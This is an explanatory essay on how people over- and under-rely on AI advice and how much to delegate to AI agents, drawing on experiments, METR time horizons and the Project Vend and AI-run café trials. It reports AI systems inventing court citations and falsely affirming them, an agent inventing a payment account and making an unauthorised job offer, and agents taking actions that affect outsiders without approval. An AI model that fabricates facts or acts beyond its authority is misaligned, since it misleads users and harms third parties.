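Research on *algorithm aversion* suggests one cause of underreliance. In 2015, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey found that people who had seen an algorithm make forecasting errors became less willing to use it, even if they had also seen it outperform a human forecaster. Losing some confidence after an error is reasonable, but switching to a worse alternative is a mistake. If the office manager's AI assistant makes errors in 3% of the plans it writes for her, and she makes errors in 8% of the plans she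 writes herself, giving up the assistant after one bad plan would raise the number of plans with errors from 30 to 80 in every 1,000.

An obvious lapse in common sense, such as advice to walk to the car wash, seems especially likely to cause this reaction. None of these studies tested this directly, but it fits Vafa and colleagues' prediction that people who see an AI fail a basic question will doubt it on a hard one.

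People are also reluctant to take AI advice for reasons that have little to do with seeing it make errors. Raees and Papangelis mention people's belief that they can decide well without advice, and their prior assumption that the system's advice is inferior. Some of the reluctance may not be specific to machines. Marcoccia and colleagues point out that people typically move only about a third of the way towards another person's advice, when moving halfway would be more accurate. If someone estimates that a job will take 90 minutes and an equally good adviser says 150, she will tend to settle on 110, when 120 would be the better estimate.

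Other experiments have found the reverse, which Logg, Minson and Moore named *algorithm appreciation* in 2019. In their studies, people often gave more weight to advice when they believed it came from an algorithm rather than a person. The two findings are compatible, because someone can prefer an algorithm's advice to a stranger's until she sees the algorithm fail.

A study's design also affects how much overreliance and underreliance it finds. Participants can overrely only when the advice is wrong and underrely only when it is right. Marcoccia and colleagues used advice that was almost always wrong, so their experiments could reveal a lot of overreliance but hardly any underreliance. A study with a system that is right 95% of the time would give people 19 chances to reject good advice for every chance to accept bad advice. Reports that people "trust AI too much" or "too little" therefore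 mean little without the system's error rate and how accurate people would have been without it.

Not using a system isn't always underreliance. Shaw and Nave's participants didn't open the chat on almost half of the questions. Since the chatbot was right only about half the time, and people without it were right 45.8% of the time, those who answered on their own lost very little accuracy on average.

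### Invented citations in court

Court cases provide evidence from outside the laboratory. In *Mata v. Avianca*, a 2023 case in New York, two lawyers filed a brief that cited court decisions invented by ChatGPT. One of them had asked ChatGPT whether a decision was real, and ChatGPT had replied that it was. The judge fined the lawyers and their firm $5,000.

Such cases matter because a lawyer has a professional duty to read what she cites, risks her reputation if she does not, and can look up a decision in a few minutes. By contrast, a mistake in Shaw and Nave's experiments cost participants at most 20 cents and an entry in a $20 lottery. The filings show that some people accept invented answers even when a mistake could damage their careers.

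Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher, keeps a public database of decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on material invented by AI. By the end of 2025 it listed more than 500 cases worldwide. Many involved people representing themselves, who may not have known that they needed to look up cited decisions, or how to do so.

The count cannot show how often people who use AI for legal work make this mistake, because nobody knows how many filings involve AI. Five hundred cases would be 1% of 50,000 such filings but 0.05% of a million. The database also leaves out invented citations that nobody noticed or that a lawyer caught before filing. The count could rise because people are checking less, because more of them are using AI, or because judges and opposing lawyers have learned what to look for. No database would record the opposite mistake, in which a lawyer distrusts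 the assistant and wastes a day redoing sound research.

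## What helps people rely on AI appropriately

Researchers have tried to improve how people use AI advice by showing them explanations, confidence ratings and sources, having them answer before they see the advice, warning them, and training them. Several of these changes lead people to accept wrong advice less often. But relying on a system appropriately also means continuing to accept its correct advice, and a change that makes people less willing to accept either kind has only made them trust the system less.

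Suppose the office manager's assistant is right on 900 of 1,000 requests, and she accepts 90% of its right answers and 80% of its wrong ones. Her firm then adds a warning to every reply, and the two rates fall to 70% and 60%. She now accepts 60 wrong answers instead of 80, but she also rejects 180 more right ones, so counting only overreliance would make the warning look more successful than it is. She would have done almost as well by randomly rejecting two in nine of the answers she used to accept. Because she redoes 200 more answers to avoid 20 errors, the warning is worth having only if she would rather redo ten answers than accept one wrong one.

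In an experiment by Lu and colleagues, a second opinion that disagreed with an AI system made people rely on the system less, whether or not the system was right (cited in Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026, *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*).

If a system is more accurate than its users, anything that makes them follow it more often will tend to raise their accuracy, even if they are no better at spotting its errors. Users' accuracy alone can therefore mislead, so a fair test has to report separately how often they follow right advice and wrong advice.

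### Explanations

Mishra and colleagues asked 240 people whether the asking prices of used cars were reasonable or too high. Each person judged 16 cars with advice from GPT-5.1, which was right about 75% of them. Some participants saw only its overall verdict. Others also saw a short explanation, separate verdicts based on the photographs and the specifications, or both.

Participants who saw everything were right 66.9% of the time, compared with 61.8% for those who saw only the verdict. They followed more of the right advice (77.4% versus 67.8%), but also more of the wrong advice (64.6% versus 56.2%). They were only slightly better at telling right advice from wrong, an ability measured by d' (0.38 versus 0.31). All the groups would have done better by accepting every verdict, which would have made them right 75% of the time.

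Showing people the separate verdicts changed their behaviour only when the verdicts agreed with each other. It then raised acceptance of right advice from 70.8% to 80.0% and of wrong advice from 62.5% to 75.0%. But the researchers had chosen cars for which the overall verdict was right 75% of the time whether or not the separate verdicts agreed, so agreement was no sign that it was right. Participants apparently took two verdicts from the same model as independent confirmation. In a real system, conflicting verdicts might be a useful sign of error, but people may need to be told so.

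*Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026) tested explanations of AI fact-checking. The study gave 208 people eight claims, each with an AI system's verdict of true or false. Half of the verdicts were wrong. Participants could use the verdict or do more research. One group saw an explanation of the verdict, another saw an explanation of what made the system more or less certain, and a third saw neither. The differences between the groups were not statistically significant.

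The table shows how often people accepted advice without and with each change. The last row gives Shaw and Nave's results for comparison.

| Change | Right advice accepted | Wrong advice accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Explanation of a car price verdict (Mishra and colleagues) | 69.9% → 74.6% | 60.0% → 62.3% |
| Separate verdicts on photos and specifications (Mishra and colleagues) | 69.8% → 74.7% | 58.1% → 64.2% |
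| Explanation of a fact-check (Warren and colleagues) | 72.8% → 76.1% | 35.5% → 39.5% |
| Explanation of the system's certainty (Warren and colleagues) | 72.8% → 71.4% | 35.5% → 32.1% |
| Rewards and feedback (Shaw and Nave) | 87.6% → 92.2% | 80.0% → 57.7% |

Only rewards and feedback clearly help people rely on AI appropriately. Mishra and colleagues also cite a meta-analysis (a statistical summary of many experiments), which found that AI advice improved people's performance but that adding explanations didn't improve it further.

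Explanations did reduce overreliance in the largest mazes that Vasconcelos and colleagues used, where people could see the suggested path go through a wall. Explanations seem to help when they make the answer easier to check. The explanations of car prices described how the model reached its answer, but gave participants no new facts about the car. Likewise, "It's only 50 metres away" is a fair explanation of why an assistant recommends walking to the car wash, but it doesn't mention that the car would stay at home.

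### Displayed confidence and expressed doubt

A confidence rating seems more promising, because it can differ between right and wrong answers. Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues, in *Too Sure for Our Own Good* (2026), gave 184 people 20 hard logic puzzles with five possible answers each. Participants answered each puzzle, then saw a simulated AI system's advice, labelled as high, medium or low confidence, and could change their answer. The system was right on 10 of the 20 puzzles. In a pilot study, people working alone answered correctly about 26% of the time.

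On eight puzzles the confidence label suited the answer, meaning it was high for a right answer or low for a wrong one. The label was misleading on seven puzzles and medium on the other five. Seeing the advice raised participants' accuracy by 20 percentage points when the label suited the answer, but by only 2 points when it was misleading.

Misleading labels caused errors in both directions. When people started with a wrong answer and saw correct advice, most switched if the label was high, but most kept their wrong answer if it was low. When they started with a correct answer and saw wrong advice, most kept their answer whatever the label, but more switched if the label was high.

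These results suggest that people follow whatever label they are given. Fregosi and colleagues think participants may have sensed when a label was misleading, because they rated advice as slightly more useful when the label was right (2.21 compared with 2.09 on a four-point scale). If they did, they seem to have made little use of it.

Some of the differences in the experiment may come from the puzzles themselves, because each puzzle had the same label for everyone. The experiment also cannot show whether people would have done better without labels, because every piece of advice had one.

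A confidence label is more useful the better it separates right answers from wrong ones. Suppose the office manager accepts 80% of answers labelled high-confidence and 30% of those labelled low-confidence. If her assistant labels 90% of its right answers and 30% of its wrong ones high-confidence, she will accept 75% of the right answers and 45% of the wrong ones. If it labels 90% of both high-confidence, as an overconfident model might, she will accept 75% of both.

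Participants in Warren and colleagues' study also followed certainty ratings that didn't indicate whether the system was right. The researchers had balanced the claims so that the system was right equally often at high and low certainty, but participants used its verdict 62.6% of the time when certainty was high and 46.5% when it was low.

Words can have an even stronger effect than labels. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) found that people relied on answers 4% of the time when they began with "I'm not sure, maybe it's", 52% with "I'm pretty sure it's" and 96% with "I am certain it's". Starting every answer with the first phrase would nearly eliminate overreliance, but hardly anyone would use the assistant's right answers either.

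In another 2024 experiment, which Warren and colleagues cite, Sunnie Kim and others found that people overrelied on a model less when it began answers with phrases such as "I'm not sure, but...". Such phrases help people rely on a model appropriately only if they appear mainly when the model is wrong. This is hardest to achieve for common-sense errors, which models often make without any sign of doubt.

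### Sources and contradictions

Sources have shown better results than anything else a designer can add to an answer. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) reports that clickable sources made people rely more on correct answers and less on incorrect ones, while explanations made them rely more on both.

The same paper found that people relied less on wrong answers when the explanation contained an inconsistency. Jo's interview-coaching assistant gave an inconsistent answer when it recommended walking and then concluded that the car had to be at the car wash. People have to notice an inconsistency for it to help. A designer can't add useful ones on purpose, but could highlight those that occur instead of hiding them.

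Some of the benefit of sources may come from their presence alone. Warren and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which participants opened at least one link only 22% to 28% of the time. The researchers in that experiment had made sure that the linked pages were accurate. A chatbot that searches the web may cite a poor page, or a good one that doesn't support its claim, and a reader who never opens the link will not find out.

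Warren and colleagues therefore made the evidence easier to reach. Each claim had two documents beside it that participants could open with a click. Almost two-thirds of the 208 participants opened both documents for every claim, and only three never opened any. Explanations seem to have replaced some of this reading, because 83% of people without an explanation opened every document, compared with 55% and 57% in the two groups that had one.

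Participants accepted 73% of the right verdicts and 36% of the wrong ones, a d' of about 1.0. That is far better than in the car price experiment, but the tasks are too different to conclude that the evidence caused the improvement. Everyone in the fact-checking experiment could open the documents, so there was no comparison group without evidence.

People can also misjudge evidence. The researchers had removed the names of the sources, and some participants treated documents with statistics as more credible. An assistant that filled its evidence with figures might persuade such readers without giving them better reasons to believe it.

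### Answering first or waiting

*Cognitive forcing* means designing a system so that people have to think before they can accept its advice. For example, it may ask users for their own prediction before showing its answer. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested this approach in 2021. Mishra and colleagues summarise the result by saying that it reduced overreliance but required more effort.

People often skip checks that seem to take more effort than they are worth. If the office manager has to write her own plan before she can see the assistant's, the assistant may save her little time. Requiring this step makes more sense for the few requests where an error would be serious than for routine ones such as a letter about a boiler.

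People who answer a question before seeing an AI's advice can still follow bad advice. Fregosi and colleagues' participants answered every puzzle before they saw the advice, and some still gave up right answers when the system was confidently wrong. But answering first leaves a record of what the person thought, which makes a disagreement harder to overlook. For an errand, even a rough answer such as "I'll drive" would be enough.

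Making people wait is a weaker measure, because they may not use the time to think about the question. Participants in a study by Mishra and colleagues had to spend at least 20 seconds on each car, and they still accepted most of the wrong advice. The study had no comparison group without the delay, so the delay may have helped a little. A delay can also make a chatbot seem more thoughtful, as in the research NYU described, and so make its errors more convincing.

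### Warnings and verification tools

Many chatbots display a warning that they can make mistakes. It is the same for right and wrong answers, so users cannot tell from it alone which ones to doubt. It can only make them more suspicious in general or remind them to check.

Liao and Sundar (2026) tested warnings and verification tools with 477 people, who believed they were helping to try out a new AI health assistant. McVerry (2026), in *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find*, describes the experiment for Penn State University. Each participant sent the chatbot one question from a prepared list and received false information in reply. The researchers varied how conversational the chatbot was. They also gave participants one of four interfaces:

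- no way to verify the answer
- a small icon warning that the information might be wrong
- an optional button for checking the answer
- a button that participants had to click before they could continue

People found false information more credible when the chatbot was more conversational. This was true even of absurd claims, such as that ginger can treat cancer better than chemotherapy. A warning icon was not enough to counter this effect. Trust fell only among people who clicked a verification button, and nearly half of those offered the button clicked it.

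It is unclear how much of that fall the optional button caused. People who choose to check an answer may already be more sceptical, so comparing them with people who didn't check could exaggerate the effect of checking. The mandatory button avoids this problem, but McVerry gives no separate result for it.

All the answers in the experiment were false, so it also can't show how a verification tool affects belief in true ones. A tool that finds supporting evidence for a true answer might make people more willing to accept it, while one that often fails to find such evidence would make them doubt true answers too. The result for conversational style has the same limitation. In Yazan and colleagues' study, a friendly style seemed to raise acceptance of both right and wrong answers, so a plainer chatbot may mostly make people accept fewer answers of both kinds.

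### Training and feedback

Designers can teach people where a system goes wrong instead of changing each answer. *Measuring and Understanding Trust Calibrations for Automated Systems* (Wischnewski, Krämer and Müller, 2023) reviewed 96 studies that tried to match people's trust to a system's abilities, some of which used training or feedback. In one study, learning about the abilities and limits of a self-driving car reduced accidents with a less capable car. In another, a practice phase helped people judge how far to trust an automated teammate. One study found that feedback after the task made no difference, while three others found benefits. The strongest evidence for feedback is still Shaw and Nave's experiment, although it combined feedback with rewards.

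The timing of help can also matter. Okamura and Yamada built a system that alerted people only when they seemed to be relying on it too much or too little. People who received these alerts did better than those who were shown information about the system's performance all the time. For this method to work, the system must be able to estimate its own accuracy at each moment, which is difficult for an assistant that answers every kind of question.

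Seeing errors can also make people too distrustful. In one of the studies, people who watched a system fall from perfect reliability to 80% judged it less reliable than people who had seen it work at 80% throughout. Training should therefore include successes and failures in roughly the proportions users will meet. If trainers overrepresent rare errors to teach people to recognise them, they should also tell people how rare those errors are.

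Wischnewski and colleagues found serious gaps in this research. None of the 96 studies took place in the field, only two concerned medicine, and few recruited experts. Most often, researchers tested calibration by checking whether people trusted a more reliable system more than a less reliable one. Someone who is 90% confident in a system that is right 95% of the time, and 85% confident in one that is right 60% of the time, would pass that test despite trusting the second system far too much. Only 18 papers compared what people did with what they ideally should have done.

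Asking people how much they trust an AI system is a poor substitute for observing how much they rely on it. *Trust and Calibration in AI-Mediated Decision Support Under Conditions of Risk* (Fike, Wang and Bashir, 2026) reviews six studies, only one of which deliberately exposed people to AI errors. In that study, by Klingbeil and colleagues, people's reliance fell less than their stated trust. A company that surveyed its staff after an error might conclude that they had become careful when they were still accepting nearly as much of the system's output as before.

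### Errors that people could catch unaided

None of the studies described here tested these measures on common-sense errors like the one about the car wash. Judging used-car prices takes some knowledge of the market, and checking a factual claim usually takes evidence. Fregosi and colleagues' puzzles were too hard for most people to solve alone. The claim about ginger comes closest to a common-sense error, since most adults would doubt it, but rejecting it still takes some knowledge of cancer treatment.

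The mazes and the reasoning questions from Shaw and Nave are more like the car wash question, because people could solve them just by thinking. People did better when errors were easier to see or when they had more reason to look for them. This suggests that attention matters more than information when people already know enough to solve the problem.

If so, some popular remedies would do little for common-sense errors. A source could confirm that the car wash is 50 metres away, and the answer would probably carry a high-confidence label. It seems more likely to help to ask the user to say first how she would make the trip, or to picture the car at the end of it, but this is only a prediction.

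Researchers could use paired questions like those in CORE-100 to test whether a prompt to picture the trip helps people judge advice. Participants would get plenty of good advice, mixed with some that misses a real constraint and some that applies a constraint that doesn't exist. The prompt would be effective if people rejected more of the bad advice and kept accepting the good, but not if they just chose to drive every time, even for errands that don't need a car, such as buying gift cards.

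### What designers and users can do

For designers, the measures with the strongest evidence come first:

1. **Give people practice with feedback.** Use questions with known answers, and include everyday errands as well as expert tasks. Shaw and Nave's results support this most strongly, although other studies of feedback disagree.
2. **Put evidence beside the answer.** Clickable sources improved how people treated both right and wrong answers, and people open documents more readily when they don't have to leave the page.
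3. **Show confidence only if it separates right answers from wrong ones.** Test this on the tasks people will actually do, because they will follow a misleading label too.
4. **Ask for the user's own answer first when an error would be costly.** This can reduce overreliance, but it takes effort, and its effect on right advice needs measuring.

General warnings and fluent explanations are poor substitutes for any of these. Designers should test whatever they choose on a mix of right and wrong AI answers, and report how often people accept each kind.

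The evidence for what users can do by themselves is weaker, because most of the experiments changed the system or the rewards and did not teach people a habit. The same order still seems sensible:

1. **Find out how the advice turned out.** A note of which plans worked gives the office manager some of the feedback that Shaw and Nave's participants received. She should record good advice that she rejected as well as bad advice that she followed.
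2. **Open the source for the claim that matters most.** A link she hasn't opened shows only that the assistant supplied one.
3. **Decide roughly what to do before reading the reply.** For an errand this takes a few seconds, and if the assistant then disagrees, she has a reason to ask why.
4. **Disregard the tone.** Friendliness and certainty can make a wrong answer more persuasive, so she could ask for plain replies, though these may make her doubt some good answers as well.

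## Handing a whole task to an AI agent

Habits like these only work if someone reads the advice before anything happens. An AI *agent* is a system that can take actions itself, such as placing orders or sending messages, and people often give one a whole task and look only at the result. The office manager can ignore an assistant's advice to walk to the car wash, and drive instead. But if she asks an agent to get the firm's car washed, it may book and pay for a time when a colleague has the car in another city, and she won't find out until the car wash calls about the missed appointment.

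Someone who delegates a task hands over choices as well as work. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) describes delegation as a series of decisions about who does what, which also transfers authority, responsibility and accountability. With an AI agent, only the authority transfers easily. The office manager can give the agent the firm's card number, but her employer will still hold her responsible for what it buys.

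### How errors compound

Suppose a task takes 50 steps, the agent gets each step right 99% of the time, and a single error spoils the result. If errors are independent, the chance of a good result is 0.99⁵⁰, or about 61%. If the agent gets each step right 99.9% of the time, the chance rises to about 95%.

| Steps the agent gets right | Success over 10 steps | Over 50 steps | Over 100 steps | Longest task with at least 80% success |
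|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 60% | 8% | 0.6% | 4 steps |
| 99% | 90% | 61% | 37% | 22 steps |
| 99.9% | 99% | 95% | 90% | 223 steps |

A good start is weak evidence that the agent will finish well. On a 50-step task, an agent that gets 99% of steps right has an 82% chance of completing the first 20 without a mistake. Even if it does, it has a 26% chance of making at least one mistake in the remaining 30.

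Real tasks can go better than this, because agents can repair some of their errors. An agent that writes software can run its code, see it fail and try again. If it repairs nine errors in ten, a success rate of 99% per step effectively becomes 99.9%. But when an agent orders the wrong item, the order usually goes through without an error message, so nothing alerts the agent to its mistake.

Errors also tend to cluster in particular tasks. Suppose an agent misunderstands the goal in 4% of tasks and gets a quarter of the steps wrong in those, but makes no errors in the rest. It still gets 99% of all steps right, but 96% of tasks succeed instead of 61%. A user who knows only the error rate per step therefore can't calculate how often whole tasks will fail, and has to count how many finished tasks failed.

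An early error can be hard to see later. If an agent has the wrong date for a meeting, it may book the room, the lunch and the trains for that date. The bookings all match, so someone who skims them will probably find nothing odd.

### What METR's time horizons show

An AI agent's *time horizon* is the length of task it can complete at a given level of reliability, measured by how long the task takes human experts. A model with a 50% time horizon of two hours should succeed half the time on tasks that take an expert two hours, though the agent itself usually works several times faster. METR, an organisation that tests the abilities of AI models, introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which found that time horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and possibly faster since 2024.

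METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* also gives 80% horizons, which are much shorter. The last column of the table shows what the 80% horizon would be if an agent were equally likely to fail in every minute of a task.

| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | 80% horizon at a constant failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4 h 49 min | 27 min | 1 h 33 min |
| Claude Mythos Preview | At least 16 h | About 3 h | At least 5 h |

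The figures for Opus 4.5 come from an older set of tasks, so the comparison between the two models is rough. But for both, requiring 80% success instead of 50% greatly shortens the tasks a user can hand over. Even at 80%, one task in five fails, which is too many for most errands. A curve of the kind METR uses, drawn through Opus 4.5's two figures, gives 95% success on tasks of about two minutes. The same calculation for Mythos Preview gives less than half an hour.

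Those last two numbers are rough extrapolations. METR does not report a 99% horizon because measuring one would take many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could distort the result. It expects horizons at higher reliability to grow at a similar rate to those at lower reliability.

The philosopher Toby Ord proposed the constant failure rate as a simple model of how agents fail. It works like radioactive decay, with the 50% horizon *h* as the half-life:

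chance of success on a task of length t = 0.5^(t/h)

This equals 80% when t is about 0.32 × h. But Opus 4.5's 80% horizon is only 0.09 of its 50% horizon, and Mythos Preview's is at most 0.19. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, Ord now thinks his model was probably wrong, and that agents become less likely to fail as a task continues. They therefore do better than his model predicts on tasks longer than the 50% horizon, but worse on shorter tasks, which people would want to delegate.

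One possible reason is that agents often go wrong near the beginning, for example by misunderstanding what the user wants. Another is that tasks of the same length differ greatly in how hard they are for an agent. On tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. If an agent fails early on the tasks it can't do, the runs still going will mostly be on tasks it can do. The failure rate would then appear to fall even if it stayed the same within each task.

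If the second reason is right, a task's length is a poor guide to whether an agent can do it. A ten-minute task may be of a kind the agent always gets wrong, in which case retrying it won't help.

The tasks in METR's tests also differ from errands in how much the agent is told. They come mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and their instructions are meant to contain everything a stranger to the project would need. A user's request for an errand usually leaves out most of that, so the agent has to fill it in with common sense. METR has found that agents do worse on messier tasks, and much worse when their work is judged as a whole instead of by an automatic test. It expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to differ by several orders of magnitude. Mythos Preview's three-hour horizon therefore doesn't mean it would have an 80% chance of successfully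 organising someone's house move.

Newer figures are scarce. METR added Mythos Preview in May 2026 and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. METR (2026) had explained in January that its tests contained relatively few tasks the latest models couldn't do.

### An AI agent in charge of a shop

In 2025 Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, gave an agent the much less tidy task of running a small shop in its San Francisco office. It did this with Andon Labs, a firm that tests AI systems. The shop was a fridge, some baskets and an iPad for payment. The agent, which ran on Claude Sonnet 3.7 and was nicknamed Claudius, chose the stock, set prices, decided when to reorder and answered customers on the company's chat system. People from Andon Labs restocked the shop.

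Claudius found suppliers quickly and refused requests for harmful items, but it lost money. Many of its mistakes were ones that a teenager with a Saturday job would probably have avoided:

- It sold Coke Zero for $3 beside a staff fridge where the same drink was free, and continued after a customer pointed this out.
- It priced metal cubes without looking up what they cost, and sold them at a loss.
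- It told customers to pay into an account that it had made up.
- When a customer offered $100 for a six-pack of a soft drink that cost $15 online, it only promised to keep the request in mind.

Claudius, an AI agent running a shop, gave Anthropic's staff a 25% discount, although they made up nearly all its customers. When one of them questioned this, Claudius agreed and announced that it would end discount codes, but within days it was offering them again. It worked for weeks and relied on notes because it could not process the shop's full history at once. An agent on a long task may need to be told about a constraint more than once.

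Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) reports that in the second phase, the company replaced the model with Claude Sonnet 4.0 and later 4.5, rewrote the instructions and added a system for tracking customers. Claudius could now always see what it had paid for each item, and it could collect payment before ordering. It still couldn't pay for anything itself, so it had to go through a person for every purchase.

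The shop did much better, and weeks with a loss largely disappeared. Anthropic says that one of the most effective changes was a procedure that made Claudius look up both the price and the delivery time of a new product before quoting either. It then quoted higher prices and longer delivery times, but they were realistic. This resembles asking a model to state what a goal requires before it answers, except that the agent also had to find the facts.

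It is hard to tell how much each change contributed, because Anthropic made so many and customers had also grown tired of asking for discounts. Adding a second agent to act as chief executive and approve or reject financial decisions clearly disappointed. Discounts fell by about 80%, but refunds tripled, store credit doubled, and the second agent approved requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it refused them. It ran on the same model as Claudius, and Anthropic says it shared many of the same blind spots, much as one chatbot often fails to catch another's mistakes.

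Some problems remained. When an employee reported shoplifting, Claudius tried to hire that person as a security guard. It had no authority to hire anyone, and its offer of $10 an hour was below California's minimum wage. The two agents also nearly agreed to a contract to buy onions in January at a fixed price, until an employee told them that a 1958 law bans such contracts. Hardly anyone has heard of that law, so missing it isn't really a failure of common sense. But a shopkeeper might have found it odd that a customer wanted a snack shop to trade in onions.

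Claudius had unusually difficult customers, because Anthropic's employees were trying to trick it. Most businesses would lose less to people like that. But the problems with the free Coke Zero and the missing price research happened without any trickery, so they are better evidence of what an ordinary user might see.

### Eggs for a café without a stove

*Anthropic's office launched an AI-run vending machine* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes how Andon Labs went from the fridge to AI-run shops and cafés within a year. In April 2026 the firm gave an agent called Luna a budget of up to $100,000 to open a shop in San Francisco. According to SFist (2026), Luna had the shop ready for opening day but forgot to schedule anyone to work there. The mistake is similar to the one in the car wash question, because a shop can't open without staff.

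An agent called Mona, which runs on Google's Gemini, manages a café in Stockholm. According to Andon Labs' own account of its first weeks, quoted by the programmer Simon Willison (2026), Mona ordered 120 eggs, although the café has no stove. When the staff said they couldn't cook them, Mona suggested the high-speed oven, and the staff had to explain that the eggs would probably explode. Mona also bought 22.5 kg of canned tomatoes for sandwiches that needed fresh ones.

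Mona, an AI agent running a café, bought 120 eggs before a barista could object. If a chatbot had only suggested the purchase, a barista would have rejected it in ten seconds. Nova News' *Can AI chatbot Mona run a coffee shop?* reports that a barista set up a "wall of shame" for such purchases. Daily Sabah's *Meet Mona* reports that the café has made more than $5,700 in sales since mid-April and has less than $5,000 of its original budget left. These figures are little evidence of how well Mona runs the café, since many new cafés lose money at first.

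Willison objects that these experiments waste the time of people who never agreed to take part. Mona applied to the police for permission to put tables outside and enclosed a sketch of a street it had never seen, which the police sent back. It also sent suppliers several emails marked "EMERGENCY" to cancel a mistaken order. Willison thinks a person should approve any action that affects outsiders. This seems right, at least until an agent has a good record with such actions, because the user can often undo an order but can't give the supplier back the wasted time.

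These anecdotes come from one company, which chose ambitious tasks partly to see what would go wrong, so they aren't a basis for estimating how often agents fail. They do show that a common-sense gap can persist despite tools, a newer model and several weeks of practice, and that people at the scene often notice the mistake as soon as they see its result.

### How much to hand over

Researchers who study *task delegability* ask which tasks people should give to machines. In 2019 Lubars and Tan surveyed people about 100 tasks, using four factors: motivation, difficulty, risk and trust. People rarely wanted to give AI full control, and mostly preferred to lead the work with its help. Trust was most closely related to how much they wanted to delegate. But a survey of preferences can't show which tasks would turn out well if delegated.

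Before handing a whole task to an AI agent, it helps to consider how easily a mistake could be undone. A user can delete a wrong calendar entry, but she can't unsend a message to a client, and cancelling a flight may cost her the whole fare. She can often divide the task just before a step that is hard to undo. For example, an agent can compare flights on its own without doing any harm, as long as someone checks its choice before it pays.

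The result also has to be easy to check. A user can check the date and price of a hotel booking in a minute, but finding out whether the agent missed a better hotel takes an hour. The user also has to see the result in time to correct it. Being able to spot a bad order at a glance helps little if she first sees the order when it is delivered.

The effort of stating all the constraints is easier to overlook. Someone who has run an office for years knows which colleague can't manage stairs, which supplier never delivers on Fridays and where the spare key is. Writing all this down may take longer than doing the task herself. The effort is more worthwhile for a weekly task, because she can reuse the list. She will still forget something, so she also needs limits that guard against mistakes she hasn't thought of, such as a $50 spending cap, which prevents a $400 mistake whatever its cause.

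Such limits should work by withholding permissions, which is safer than telling an agent not to use them. Several times in 2026, agents took actions that nobody had authorised.

Some tasks need the user's own judgement. An agent can book a table for a leaving party, but who should give the speech depends on what people in the office think of one another. The user couldn't easily write a test for the right answer, and might not recognise a bad choice until the party.

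A user can turn her answers into one of four levels of delegation:

| Level | What the agent does | When it is suitable |
|---|---|---|
| Draft | Prepares a plan or message for a person to act on | The task needs the person's judgement, or nearly every step is hard to undo |
| Act with approval | Does the work but stops before payments, messages and other lasting steps | The person can quickly judge the steps that matter |
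| Act within limits | Finishes the task under a restriction such as a spending cap, and a person checks the result | Mistakes are easy to see and cheap to undo |
| Act unchecked | Finishes the task, and a person looks at a few results afterwards | Mistakes cost little, and a record of similar tasks shows that they are rare |

She should not average the answers, because a good score on one can't always make up for a bad score on another. An agent that deletes the only copy of a contract has done lasting damage, however quickly she notices.

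*HAIF* (2026), a proposed framework for teams that work with AI, also assigns each delegated task a level of autonomy. Teams keep a register of what they have delegated, at what level, why, and how well it has gone. They plan time for checking and record error rates, including how often they accept wrong output. Every delegation must also be reversible, meaning a person can take the task back without friction or stigma. This rule is useful because an organisation under pressure to be productive tends to increase delegation and seldom reduces it. A register would be excessive for a household, but a note saying "orders too much, check quantities" might be enough.

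### What experienced users do

Data from real use show that people give agents more freedom over time. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined how people use Claude Code, its programming agent, which by default asks permission before each action. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let it act without asking in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, this had risen to over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. (A turn is a stretch of work between the agent starting and stopping.)

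Anthropic interprets this as a change from approving every action to watching and stepping in. That is plausible, and watching has an advantage, since people who click "yes" 50 times in a row probably stop reading. But the data don't show whether users interrupted at the right moments or how many errors they missed. Users who reach 750 sessions may also have been more trusting from the start, because those who had bad experiences could have stopped using the product.

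When users interrupted Claude Code, 32% of the time it was to supply missing technical context or a correction. Claude Code also stopped on its own, most often to offer a choice of approaches (35% of stops) and sometimes to clarify a vague request (13%). It asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. Stopping to ask helps with gaps that the agent detects, but it would not have helped the café, because Mona ordered the eggs without any sign that something was missing.

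Anthropic concludes that models can handle more autonomy than users give them. It cites METR's estimate that Claude Opus 4.5 can complete tasks that take a person nearly five hours, while even the longest turns in Claude Code last about 42 minutes. Anthropic says the two numbers are not directly comparable, since the first measures a person's working time and the second measures the agent's. The five-hour figure is also for tasks that the model fails half the time. For 80% success, the figure is 27 minutes, so users may have good reason to hold back. Anthropic also sells these agents and benefits if people use them more freely.

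Other users reach Claude through software that companies build on it. Among nearly a million actions of this kind, Anthropic estimates that 73% had a person involved in some way and 0.8% were irreversible. Even a small share adds up over a long task, as errors do. If irreversible actions were spread evenly, a task with 50 actions would have a 33% chance of including at least one (1 − 0.992⁵⁰). They are probably concentrated in certain tasks, so many tasks will have none and a few will have several. The estimates are also uncertain, because Claude itself classified the actions and Anthropic could not see everything its customers' systems did.

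Nearly half of those actions were in software engineering, where programmers can test the result and go back to an earlier version. Someone who has learned at work to let an agent work without interruption may have to be more careful when it books her holiday.

### Whether delegation weakens the ability to check

People who step in only when something goes wrong must still be able to recognise the problem, and they may get worse at this if they lose practice. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors look for growths in the bowel, some of which can turn into cancer. AI systems can mark possible growths on the screen while the doctor works.

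*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes a 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues of 19 experienced doctors in four Polish centres. In the three months before the centres introduced AI, the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of procedures. In the three months afterwards, they found at least one in 22.4% of the procedures they did without AI. The review found no other direct evidence of such a loss. It also notes that the procedures were not randomly assigned, so a different mix of patients or a change of season could explain part of the fall.

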